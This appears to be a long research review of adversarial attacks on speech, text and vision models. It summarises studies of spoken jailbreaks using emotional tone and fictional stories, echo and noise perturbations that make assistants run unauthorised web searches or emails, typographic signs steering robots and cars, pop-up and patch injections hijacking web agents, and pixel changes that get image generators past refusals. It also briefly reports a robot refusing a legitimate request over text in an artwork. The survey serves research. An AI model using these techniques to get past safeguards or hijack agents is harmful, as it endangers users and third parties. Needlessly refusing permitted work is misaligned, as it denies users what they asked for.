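When a person is listening, researchers can measure how far an attacker can go without raising the listener's suspicion. Travers and colleagues did this for voice identification, using Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in place of a bank's trained staff. The workers first heard six samples, some harmless and some attacked, along with the correct rating for each. They then rated 30 more as normal, abnormal or unsure.

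The test included three plain tones as a check. The team excluded anyone who rated a tone as normal, admitted to answering at random or couldn't hear the samples properly. That left 119 of the 150 people.

| What people heard | Share of ratings that were "abnormal" |
|---|---|
| Speech with an added tone | 94.4% |
| Song with a hidden command | 93.7% |
| Attack that imitates another recording's features, large change | 75.6% |
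| Travers and colleagues' own attack, large change | 61.8% |
| Noisy but harmless speech | 46.2% |
| Harmless speech chosen at random | 30.0% |

The song came from Devil's Whisper, a later version of the attack by Yuan and colleagues. Devil's Whisper was carefully designed to hide the command, but that made almost no difference here, because a song sounds strange when a customer is supposed to be speaking. Adding a tone takes much less effort and did about as badly.

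Listeners were also suspicious of harmless recordings. Bank staff who rejected every call that sounded abnormal would turn away many real customers with bad phone lines, so an attacker doesn't need to sound perfect. Even when one standard gradient-based attack made large, clearly audible changes, people called about half of its samples normal, 5 percentage points more than for noisy harmless speech.

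When the changes were a hundred times smaller, listeners rated both this attack and the team's own attack normal almost as often as clean harmless speech. They rated both normal at least 13.7 points more often than randomly chosen harmless speech. But the team had hand-picked the recordings used for the attacks because they weren't too noisy, and hadn't filtered the random ones, so clean speech is the fairer comparison.

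The study has other weaknesses. It used only six harmless recordings, and the 46.2% comes from the two noisy ones, so another pair could easily have given a different figure. Everyone heard the samples in the same order, on their own equipment. A fraud investigator would get much more training than six examples, and an experienced one might catch more. But the workers knew that some samples would be abnormal, which probably made them more suspicious than someone answering an ordinary call.

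### What readers find unnatural

Readers can see every word an attacker replaces in a text, so many attacks on text classifiers swap words for near-synonyms. The goal is to change the classifier's answer while a reader still takes the text for normal writing with the original meaning.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested nine of these attacks on 378 people. The texts were short English reviews of films and businesses, and the attacked versions had already fooled a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. People thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals. For the attack that aroused the least suspicion, the figure was 46.5%.

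Some attacks also changed what the review meant to people. Readers correctly labeled 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the attacked reviews, and for two of the attacks only 55.4%, not much better than guessing. If a swap turns a bad review into one that people read as good, a classifier that labels it positive is arguably correct.

Clear writing made the biggest difference to readers' suspicion. They suspected 86.8% of the attacked reviews whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, close to the rate for original reviews. Suspicion also rose with the number of replaced words. The study spread its sample across attacks that replaced different shares of the words, up to 40%, so the overall suspicion rate of 60.3% may be too high for an attacker who needs to replace only a few. The study also used only reviews of 50 words or fewer, and readers knew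 that a program might have altered them.

People might write better attacks than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words in film reviews. After every attempt, the participants saw the classifier's answer, with the words that influenced it most highlighted. In one review, changing "boggles" to "amazes" and "dullest" to "simplest" fooled the classifier. Other people then rated how positive and how natural the edited reviews were.

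| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Successful attacks that kept the original sentiment | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People did worse than the best programs at both fooling the classifier and keeping the sentiment, but they needed far fewer tries. This comparison slightly favors people, because it leaves out the queries that the system used to highlight the important words. Among the attacks that worked and kept the sentiment, Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between people's attacks and any program's. The estimates were imprecise, so there could still be a real difference.

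The practice exercises show more about what an attacker needs. When participants could write a whole review themselves, 80% of their attempts fooled the classifier. When they could replace words in someone else's review without having to keep its meaning, 86% did. The rate dropped to 49% only when they had to preserve both the meaning and the grammar. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument, since an attacker who can start from scratch, such as someone posting fake reviews, avoids the constraint that makes the task hard.

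### When papers measure signals instead of asking people

Human studies like these are uncommon. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed earlier work on text attacks and found only six papers that had tested both whether the meaning survived and whether the writing seemed natural, five of which had asked fewer than ten people. Others relied on automatic measures of similarity. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found the same gap for images in *SCOOTER*. They studied attacks that ignore the perturbation budget and make changes meant to look natural, such as giving a wall a new colour. Many papers proposing such attacks had used only automatic scores or had not checked image quality at all.

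The researchers tested six of the attacks on 346 people. Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, and rated every picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To pass, an attack's average rating had to be within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference, which can happen because a study is too small.

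All six attacks failed. The best, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, while the real photographs shown with it averaged 0.59, a gap more than five times the permitted margin. AdvPP fooled the target classifier on only 8% of the images, while Natural Color Fool, the attack people found easiest to spot, fooled it on 92%.

Fazlija and colleagues describe this as a test of imperceptibility, but people judged whether each picture looked real, without comparing it with its original. That is closer to what Travers and colleagues call plausibility, so the attacks failed the easier of the two tests. The test conditions were unfavorable to the attacks, however. The viewers were looking for signs of editing, and the team had chosen a classifier trained to resist small changes, which may have made larger changes necessary. Someone scrolling past a photograph online would probably notice less.

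The automatic scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from people. Natural Color Fool, which people found the most obvious, came first on a combined score from eight measures, and AdvPP came second to last. A paper that reported only the automatic scores could have presented Natural Color Fool as the most natural attack.

Similar problems affect sound. In its main results, *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* measures sound quality only by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the speech with the strength of the change. A 20-person listening test in the appendix shows that this ratio can be misleading, because it doesn't distinguish damage to sound quality from damage to the speaker's voice. Two older attacks in the comparison, E2E-VGuard and AudioShield, differed by 15 decibels, which means AudioShield's changes were more than 30 times as powerful relative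 to the speech. Yet listeners rated their sound quality nearly the same, at 2.67 and 2.63 out of 5, while their scores for preserving the speaker's voice differed widely, at 3.98 and 1.66.

Cost is one reason researchers skip human tests, though the amounts are modest. Fazlija and colleagues put the price of testing one attack at about £215. They also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, at about $5 for nearly 3,000 images. It recognised most of the altered images from five of the attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack people also found hardest to spot. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a simple test of ordinary pixel changes, in which people saw 50 images with perturbation budgets from zero to 8 brightness levels and were asked whether each had been altered.

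## In audio, how do natural speech attacks compare with engineered sound?

Natural speech is the easier way to attack audio-language models. The attacker needs only a voice, or a program that imitates one, and can try each recording on the target. Engineered sound can make a model produce a chosen sentence that nobody in the room has heard, but the attacker usually needs the parameters of the target or a closely related model. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 test only one kind of attack, and their goals and models differ, so the attack with the highest success rate isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

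### What became of the older attacks

The distorted commands of 2016, the ultrasonic commands of 2017 and the altered songs of 2018 all targeted speech recognisers, which turn sound into text. In 2018 and 2019 researchers added a fourth method, based on an effect in human hearing called masking. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches harder to hear, both while it plays and briefly before and after. MP3 files rely on masking to save space, storing less precise versions of the sounds that listeners would miss.

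An attacker can calculate how loud an added sound can be before people hear it, for each short slice of a recording and each frequency band. The attacker then runs the same gradient search used for images, but penalises any part of the change that exceeds this level. Schönherr and colleagues (2018) and Qin and colleagues (2019) both hid commands for speech recognisers this way.

The defender can use the same calculation to delete everything below that level with little effect on what people hear. The attacker then has to put the change where people might notice it. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their 2026 experiments because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes masked changes.

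Ultrasound attacks have stayed effective for longer. The microphone turns the signal back into speech, so the attacker can deliver any sentence without knowing anything about the model. Replacing the speech recogniser with an audio-language model leaves this step unchanged. In 2026, Ling and colleagues continued this method by delivering whole spoken prompts through ordinary loudspeakers.

The distorted commands and songs depended more on the specific recogniser they targeted. Even in 2018, a change calculated for one recogniser often failed on another, and there is little reason to expect the old samples to work on today's models. Attackers still use the same search for such changes, but now to control the text that a model generates instead of the transcript.

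### How tone reaches the model

Many earlier voice assistants transcribed speech first and passed only the words to a language model. A panicked request and a calm one with the same words produced the same transcript, so tone couldn't affect the answer. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these assistants with end-to-end models, which skip the transcript.

An end-to-end model has an audio encoder that turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers. Those numbers can reflect pitch, rhythm and accent as well as words. In the most common design, a small network called an adapter converts them into the same form as the language model's text input. Other models replace each list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, much like rounding, and treat the entries as extra words in the language model's vocabulary. A few models combine the two designs. In all these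 designs, the language model processes the sound alongside any written text, and the speaker's tone can influence what it generates next.

If developers train a model to refuse harmful requests mainly with written examples and calm speech, the training may work less well on a voice that sounds unlike those examples. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, found some evidence of this inside Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing, and measured how far the activity pointed along it for different recordings. Neutral speech scored 0.42, fast speech −0.18 and panicked speech −0.31. They call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one model. Another possible explanation is that the model treats distress as a sign of an emergency in which it should help.

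### The same words in a different voice

In their main experiment, Qian and Li kept the words of each harmful request fixed and changed only how a synthetic voice spoke them. After removing faulty recordings, they had 95 requests spoken in six ways.

| Delivery | Requests that Qwen2-Audio answered harmfully, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
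| Whispered | 28 |
| At least one of the six | 44 |

The commanding version used a different, male voice, so its result may partly reflect the change of speaker. Without that version, the total falls only to 40. Each delivery also changed several things at once. For example, panicked speech was faster and more variable in pitch than neutral speech, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

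Emotional wording got far fewer requests answered than emotional delivery. The model answered 11 requests when urgent, angry or authoritative phrases were added but spoken in a flat voice. The paper compares this with 44 for emotional delivery, which appears to be the total over six tries. A single panicked recording of each request still got 38 answers, so the extra tries don't explain the gap.

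Real voices had a similar effect to synthetic speech. Three people each recorded 20 requests in both a panicked and a commanding tone. The model answered 25 of the 60 panicked recordings (42%) and 19 of the 60 commanding ones (32%), compared with 40% and 31% for synthetic speech. The sample is small, though, and all three speakers read the same requests.

Qwen2-Audio seems unusually sensitive to tone. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the six deliveries together succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (16%), compared with about 2% for neutral speech alone. Yu and colleagues found an even smaller effect when they read plain harmful requests in an urgent voice. The success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on a real-time version of GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Out of 300 requests, those increases are about two and four more successes, respectively.

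### Stories matter more than tone

A story increased the success of spoken attacks far more than urgency did. Yu and colleagues had a synthetic voice read aloud an existing written jailbreak that places the harmful request inside several layers of fiction. On the same set of requests and in a neutral voice, this raised the success rate from 1.0% to 47.3% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 88.0% on Gemini.

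They then read the stories in five styles drawn from research on persuasion, such as authoritative or warm. Averaged over three sets of requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 42% of the written stories, 48% of those read in a neutral voice and 54% to 57% of those read in the persuasive styles. Gemini gave harmful answers to 87% of the stories read in a neutral voice and 85% to 89% of those read in the persuasive styles.

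The third model, Qwen2.5-Omni, was easier to attack in writing than in speech. It refused in only 13% of the failed spoken attempts, and in the rest it stopped too early, repeated itself or did both, so the difference doesn't mean that it was better at refusing spoken requests.

The highest success rate in *Now You Hear Me*, 98.26% on Gemini, came from an automated attacker that rewrote each request over 30 rounds and kept the delivery style that scored best in each round. With an ordinary voice, the same procedure reached 89.61%, so most of the success came from rewriting. In a small test with human speakers, an authoritative voice succeeded with 11 of 20 stories on GPT-4o and a plain voice with 9. On Gemini, the counts were 14 and 12.

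These rates show that a spoken story could overcome refusal training that stopped almost every plain request. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024, so the rates don't describe the assistants that OpenAI and Google offer now.

### One story against twenty voices

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published the broadest comparison of spoken jailbreaks, which tested ten open models, some of them much newer. A synthetic voice read 100 harmful requests, and the models received only the audio. In three of the attacks, an AI model first rewrote each request once. One attack turned it into a conventional jailbreak prompt, another into a role-playing story, and the third into one item among harmless tasks.

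The other two attacks tried 20 recordings of each request and counted a success if any recording worked. The first varied the voice's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The second applied ordinary audio effects, such as pitch changes, added noise, echo and compression.

The team also tested two defences. The first was VoiceShield, a separate model that checks the recording and blocks requests it classifies as harmful. The second was a written instruction for the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer the rest normally.

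| Attack | Tries | No defence | VoiceShield | Written instruction | Seconds per request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Conventional jailbreak prompt | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 |
| Story | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 |
| Request among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 |
| Voice variations | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 |
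| Audio effects | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

The voice variations have the highest success rate, but they were given 20 attempts and the story only one. An attacker who wrote 20 different stories would probably do better than 37.6%. Even with one attempt, the story succeeded more often than the 20 voices on three of the ten models, including the two largest.

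The 45.8% can't be easily converted into a rate for one try. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 3%, but the first of the 20 recordings was the plain version, and plain speech alone succeeded 7.1% of the time. This is probably because requests differ a lot in difficulty, so some succeed repeatedly while others fail in all 20 recordings.

The voice variations also differed in language. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages. Some of the successes may therefore come from weaker safety training in those languages rather than from accent or emotion. Qian and Li kept the words the same, so their results are better evidence about tone.

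The audio effects differ from the engineered sounds in the rest of this section because Feng and colleagues chose them at random instead of searching for a change that fools a particular model. They also checked that the speech stayed intelligible, so a person would hear a harmful request with some echo or noise and still understand it. The experiment didn't include optimised perturbations, so the 22.3% result can't be used to estimate their effect.

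The most effective attack also differed between models. On NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, the story succeeded for 5% of requests and the audio effects for 62%. On Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, the story succeeded for 45% and the effects for 1%. An average over ten models doesn't show these differences, so a developer would need to test each attack on the specific model.

Neither defence was clearly better. VoiceShield stopped nearly all the conventional jailbreak prompts and more than half of the stories, but it barely affected the voice variations. The written instruction worked against all of these attacks, but it also led to refusals of 46.1% of harmless requests. Those requests included sensitive subjects, such as a story about a character who uses heroin, so people with everyday questions would probably meet fewer refusals. On one small model, the instruction also made the voice variations more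 successful, raising their success rate from 12% of requests to 22%.

Feng and colleagues count time as a disadvantage for the attacker and conclude that the story is the more practical threat. But 75 seconds is not long for someone who wants one harmful answer. The 20 attempts may matter more, because a provider that logs requests could notice the same question arriving in 20 different voices.

### Speaking through an echo

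Unlike these jailbreaks, AudioHijack, the echo attack by Chen and colleagues, is meant to let a third party control someone else's assistant. The attacker tunes the echo until the model's reply includes a sentence the attacker chose.

Two problems make the tuning difficult. The first is that some models round sounds to the nearest codebook entry. A tiny change to the recording usually leaves that entry the same, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. AudioHijack gets around this by calculating the gradient as if the model used a weighted mixture of entries, though the model still picks a single one.

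The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask, so the team tuned each recording on 100 different instructions and tested it on 100 others. They also added a term to the search that increased the model's attention to the recording, meaning the weight the recording gets when the model chooses its next word. On one model, recordings tuned on a single instruction worked for 18% to 65% of new instructions, while those tuned on many worked for more than 77%. For recordings tuned on many instructions, the attention term raised the success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points.

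The team tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. An older model, SpeechGPT, was the main exception, at 15% to 42%. Its codebook has only 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,000 for the other two models of this type, and this coarser rounding probably gives the attacker less control over the model.

Longer recordings also weakened the attack. The attack worked 97% of the time when the team altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, but only 58% of the time with the same 15 seconds in a ten-minute recording. Altering 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%. The calculations took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics processors.

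These rates aren't comparable with those for spoken jailbreaks, because many of AudioHijack's targets were sentences that no safety training would prevent, such as a claim that the recording is empty or a promise to talk like a pirate. Making a model say such things is easier than making it explain something its developer trained it to refuse. In the more serious tests, which involved tools, three models made unauthorised web searches, downloaded files or emailed calendar entries.

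The attack also worked on commercial services. Recordings made using a public copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal caused the intended behaviour in 53% to 98% of trials on Microsoft's hosted version. The Mistral results given earlier were similar when the hosted model closely matched the public one. In each case, the attacker had the parameters of a model closely related to the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still transfer poorly between model families, so the results don't extend to companies that publish nothing similar to the model they sell.

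An attacker could simply speak the instruction somewhere in the recording. Chen and colleagues reject this option because the user would hear it and some models don't follow spoken instructions. The first objection applies only if someone listens, and in one of their own scenarios an agent collects audio from web pages or messages by itself. A spoken instruction might work there without any engineered sound.

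### A closer comparison

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents WhisperInject, an attack that is easier to compare with spoken jailbreaks because both aim for harmful answers. The attack first searches for a harmful answer in the model's own style, with another AI model scoring each attempt. It then alters a recording of a harmless question about the weather until the model responds with that answer.

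The paper reports an average success rate of 60% to 78% across five open models. Its detailed results range from 46% to 81%, depending on the set of requests and which of three automatic judges decided whether an answer was harmful.

The comparison by Feng and colleagues also tested one of those models, Phi-4-Multimodal, on the same 100 requests. WhisperInject succeeded on 34% according to its strictest judge and on 73% according to the other two. A single spoken story succeeded on 20%, and 20 voice variations on 53%. The studies used different judges, so it isn't clear whether the engineered attack did better than the spoken ones. But WhisperInject needed far more resources. It requires the model's parameters and took 10 to 15 minutes per request on a high-end processor, while the voice variations took just over a minute and required only the ability to send audio.

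Dingeto and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread such audio through a viral video. The viewer would then be the victim, so it would matter whether the video sounds normal. When the user wants the harmful answer, disguising the request as a question about the weather helps only if it gets the request past a filter.

### Did people listen to the samples?

There is little evidence from listeners that people won't notice these attacks. Chen and colleagues call their audio imperceptible but didn't test it on people. They relied on automatic measures, with an echoing copy as the reference. One measure predicts how people would rate speech quality on a scale that ends at about 4.5. AudioHijack scored 3.16 on it, while simply adding noise scored 2.23 at best. Shaping the change as an echo clearly helps, but AudioHijack's score suggests that people might still hear a difference.

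Dingeto and colleagues asked six people only whether the audio sounded like the sentence about the weather, and all six said yes. The words were therefore still recognisable, but people can recognise a sentence through loud static. The smallest change they tested could reach a fifth of the maximum amplitude. Their audio scored 0.70 on an automatic measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1, whereas AudioHijack scored 0.92. Listeners would very likely have noticed the noise if anyone had asked about it.

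A better test would be to ask people whether each recording seemed normal in its setting, as Travers and colleagues did for calls to a bank. The natural speech attacks also need this test if a third party is to use them, because a listener who clearly hears a panicked voice in a cooking video may still wonder why it is there.

### Through the air

An attack on a device in someone's home may also have to work after the sound has passed through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. The room adds echo and background noise, and the equipment weakens some frequencies. Developers have to make voice assistants work with speech that has passed through a room, because that is how people normally use them, but these distortions may stop a carefully tuned perturbation from working.

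In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used access to Qwen2-Audio's parameters to search for short bursts of noise that made the model output a command. The noise worked every time when they gave the model the file directly, but never when they played the same kind of noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone.

They then changed the search so that the noise had to work under varied conditions. At each step, the program shifted the noise in time, added other noise and removed random bands of frequencies. Shifts and added noise alone still gave 0%. Shifts with removed frequencies gave 70%, and all three gave 100%.

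| Source | What came through the loudspeaker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2016 | Command distorted into noise | 82 of 100 playings |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2018 | Song with an embedded command | 96% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025 | Noise tuned for direct file input | 0% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025 | Noise tuned for varied conditions | 100% |
| Qian and Li, 2026 | Harmful requests in emotional voices | Below the rate for direct file input; no figure given |

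The 100% success rate is limited evidence because it comes from running the model ten times with different random choices, not from testing many rooms and devices. A run counted as a success if the model wrote the words of the command, and no real assistant had to wake up or send money. The recorded noise also stopped working when the team changed the recording's sample rate by 20% in either direction or passed it through a neural audio compressor. An attacker who expected those steps could include them in the search, but the team didn't try that.

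AudioHijack and WhisperInject haven't passed even this limited test, because both teams sent their audio to the models as files. That setup is realistic for an uploaded meeting recording, but it is weaker evidence for the viral video scenario that Dingeto and colleagues describe, in which sound from one device takes over others nearby.

The evidence for natural speech is also thin. Qian and Li played their recordings from a phone one metre away in a quiet room and still got harmful answers, but less often. They published no counts, so the size of the drop is unknown. Their results with human voices are better evidence, because those voices reached the model through a microphone and worked about as well as synthetic speech.

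## In images, how do readable and natural-looking attacks compare with pixel changes?

Anyone who can print a sign can try to mislead a model that looks at images, because attacks with readable words require no access to the model's parameters. In recent experiments, such words have steered robots, driving systems and agents that operate a screen. Small pixel changes can still make several leading models from 2026 misperceive an image, but they are much less reliable for making a closed model carry out a command or answer a harmful request. For that, the attacker usually needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one.

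### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. A vision encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers), which the model then converts into the form in which it receives words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) write this process as y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)), where f_v encodes the image I, f_t encodes the written prompt p, and the language model f_l combines the two to produce the answer y. Because the image and the prompt arrive in the same form, the language model has no reliable way to tell its user's instructions from words in the picture.

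Many vision encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP also learned to read, probably because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. In 2021 OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when they stuck a note with the word "iPod" on it.

A pixel attack can reach the same vectors without writing anything. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, start from one image and search for a small change that gives it the vector of something else:

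maximise Σ Sim(f(x), f(target)) subject to ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε

Sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over several public encoders f. The target can be another picture or a piece of text. When the search started from random noise with the text "Elon Musk is smoking" as its target, it produced an image containing a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words.

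### Words as labels and orders

*SCAM* (2025) tested models on photographs of real scenes containing misleading words. Encoders that cut the picture into smaller squares were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because they read small writing better. Larger encoders weren't noticeably harder to mislead.

Newer models still make this mistake. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested suggesting a wrong answer through the written prompt, speech or text in the picture. On one set of questions, text in the picture worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gave the attacker's answer 56.7% of the time. The written prompt worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46.6%. People and models also don't always read the same words. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that models read only one of two legible layers of text in an image.

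A robot that misreads a sign can cause a physical accident. Burbano and colleagues showed a sign saying "Proceed" to a driving system based on GPT-4o while pedestrians were crossing. The system correctly stopped, but it drove on when the team changed the sign's colours and kept the word.

The method searches for the wording, colour, font, size and position that work best across several images of a scene. The attacker needs only the model's outputs, but is assumed to know the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In simulation, the signs succeeded 72.8% of the time against a drone choosing where to land, 81.8% against the driving system and 95.5% against a drone tracking an object. The success rate was at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

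These signs are mostly human-plausible, since a passer-by can read and understand the order. The colours are an exception. No person would drive into a crossing because a sign had changed colour, so that part of the attack affects only the machine.

A robot can't avoid the problem by ignoring all writing. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user who was unaware of a note warning of wet paint asked a robot arm run by GPT-4o to box a toy, and the arm ignored the warning. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes malicious instructions that look just like safety notices or sticky notes. *RIPA* (2026) points out that checking what the user types doesn't help here, because the command enters through the robot's sensors.

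Agents that operate a screen face a similar problem with pop-ups. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups with six ordinary messages, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The button led to a fake sign-in page, a permission page or a malicious download, but the screen didn't show where it led. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its parameters. An AI model rewrote the message and adjusted the page's appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence or the agent.

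Across 21 combinations of agent type and defence, the agent completed the harmful action about 92% of the time on average. The pop-ups would fool many people too, since someone who understands the request "Please sign in again" may not notice that the page belongs to an attacker.

### Ordinary scenes and disguises

An attack can also rely on what a scene shows instead of on text in it, as the prosthetic disguise in Gilmer and colleagues' example does. Computer edits meant to look natural have been less convincing, at least to the viewers in Fazlija and colleagues' tests, who were looking for them.

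Jailbreaks use scenes and layouts to disguise a harmful request. The simplest, *FigStep* (2023), typesets the request as a picture and asks the model to fill in the answer. On a model built on Meta's LLaMA-2, this raised the attack success rate from 23.8% for the plain question to 82.6%. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks work because developers usually do safety training on text, so a model may refuse a typed request but answer the same request in a picture.

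Jia and colleagues tested FigStep and more elaborate disguises on newer models. They counted only answers that were harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed.

| How the image presents the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typeset as a picture (FigStep) | 4.2% | 4.2% | 15.8% | 28.3–51.3% |
| Split between a picture and the typed text (HIMRD) | 5.1% | 0.5% | 30.6% | 7.5–44.3% |
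| Surrounded by distracting pictures (CS-DJ) | 9.7% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 21.6–39.5% |
| Encoded, for the model to decode (MML) | 15.3% | 7.5% | 50.7% | 0.3–54.7% |

Typeset requests had mostly stopped working on the strongest closed models by late 2025. *StructBreak* (2026) attributes this to better text recognition and defences aimed at this attack, and instead hides the request in the structure of a complicated diagram. This works only if the model can decode the request. DeepSeek-VL2, which gave the 0.3%, also scored unusually low for answering the question at all, so it may have failed to understand the request rather than refused it.

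Success also varies with font size and viewing conditions. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found that models differ so much in what misleads them that no single defence suits them all.

### Patches

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a visible but meaningless patch on web pages that an agent visited while doing a harmless task. The patch was meant to make the agent type a command into a terminal, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. They tuned a separate patch for each of five open models, using that model's parameters, and kept it at a fixed position on the page.

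The models wrote the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the harmful change happened in 20.3%. Judging the attack by the models' text alone would therefore overestimate its success by a factor of about four. In some of the successful cases, the agent then returned to the user's task.

Patches are harder to use in the physical world. Burbano and colleagues note that a patch must be large enough and seen from a suitable angle, and that smaller changes often disappear in real-world noise. Written signs are subject to the same conditions, but developers want their models to read signs from different distances and angles, which helps the attack.

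### Pixel changes that alter what a model sees

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues built their attacks on public CLIP models, without access to the parameters of the commercial models they tested. They used projected gradient descent and, for most attacks, limited the change to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Attacker's goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model calls a real historical photograph fake | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6), 67.5% (GPT-5.4), 97.5% (Grok 4.2), 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
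| Model names a celebrity the attacker chose | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| Model fails to name the right celebrity | 84.4% to 95.6% across four models |
| Image generator accepts an explicit photograph for editing | 70% to 100% across three models |
| Image generator edits a picture of a public figure | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |

The image generators had refused every unaltered picture of the last two kinds. Such an attack works as a jailbreak but contains no instruction to misbehave. The model misidentifies the subject as a toy or a stranger, so training it to refuse more firmly wouldn't help.

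The results for historical photographs come from only eight pictures, each tested five times. The team also picked suitable images by hand, though a real attacker could do the same and test each one privately before using it.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives more recent examples. In their ordinary browser interfaces, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. These examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work on these models but not how often it does.

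Better search methods have also improved transfer. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) builds on a method that concentrates the change on meaningful details by comparing small regions of the two images instead of the whole images.

These attacks may be the kind of case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find in 2018. A user who asks a chatbot about a photograph is looking at it too, so an obvious alteration would give them a reason to doubt the answer. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue that the harm is possible here because the change is imperceptible.

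The team's own images are a little less subtle than that argument requires. The team acknowledges that attentive people may see the changes, especially at high resolution, but didn't measure how many would. When the team reduced the limit to 4 levels, the models almost never named the chosen celebrity. Still, most users have no original to compare with, so they may not suspect an image that looks slightly grainy.

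### Pixel changes that alter what a model does

Making pixel changes act as a command is harder than using them to change what a model recognizes in an image. An attacker can change what the model recognizes by fooling only its vision encoder, and different companies' encoders seem to represent pictures in similar ways. Controlling the text the model writes also requires controlling how a particular language model responds to the vectors the encoder produces.

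*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) searched on a large scale for images that would jailbreak many models and found that broad transfer was very difficult. Even two initially identical models could stop sharing a weakness if they went through different training stages. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to images that fit one model's quirks too closely, and its method avoids this by restricting the search and targeting a meaning instead of exact words.

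Hijacking an agent also depends on access to the model. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered one product or profile picture so that an agent would click on it instead of its original choice. They used the parameters of the agents' open models to search for the changes, and varied the position of the picture and its neighbours during the search. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. For one of the two agents tested on public websites, 86.9% of attacked tasks ended in the purchase, booking or choice that the attacker wanted.

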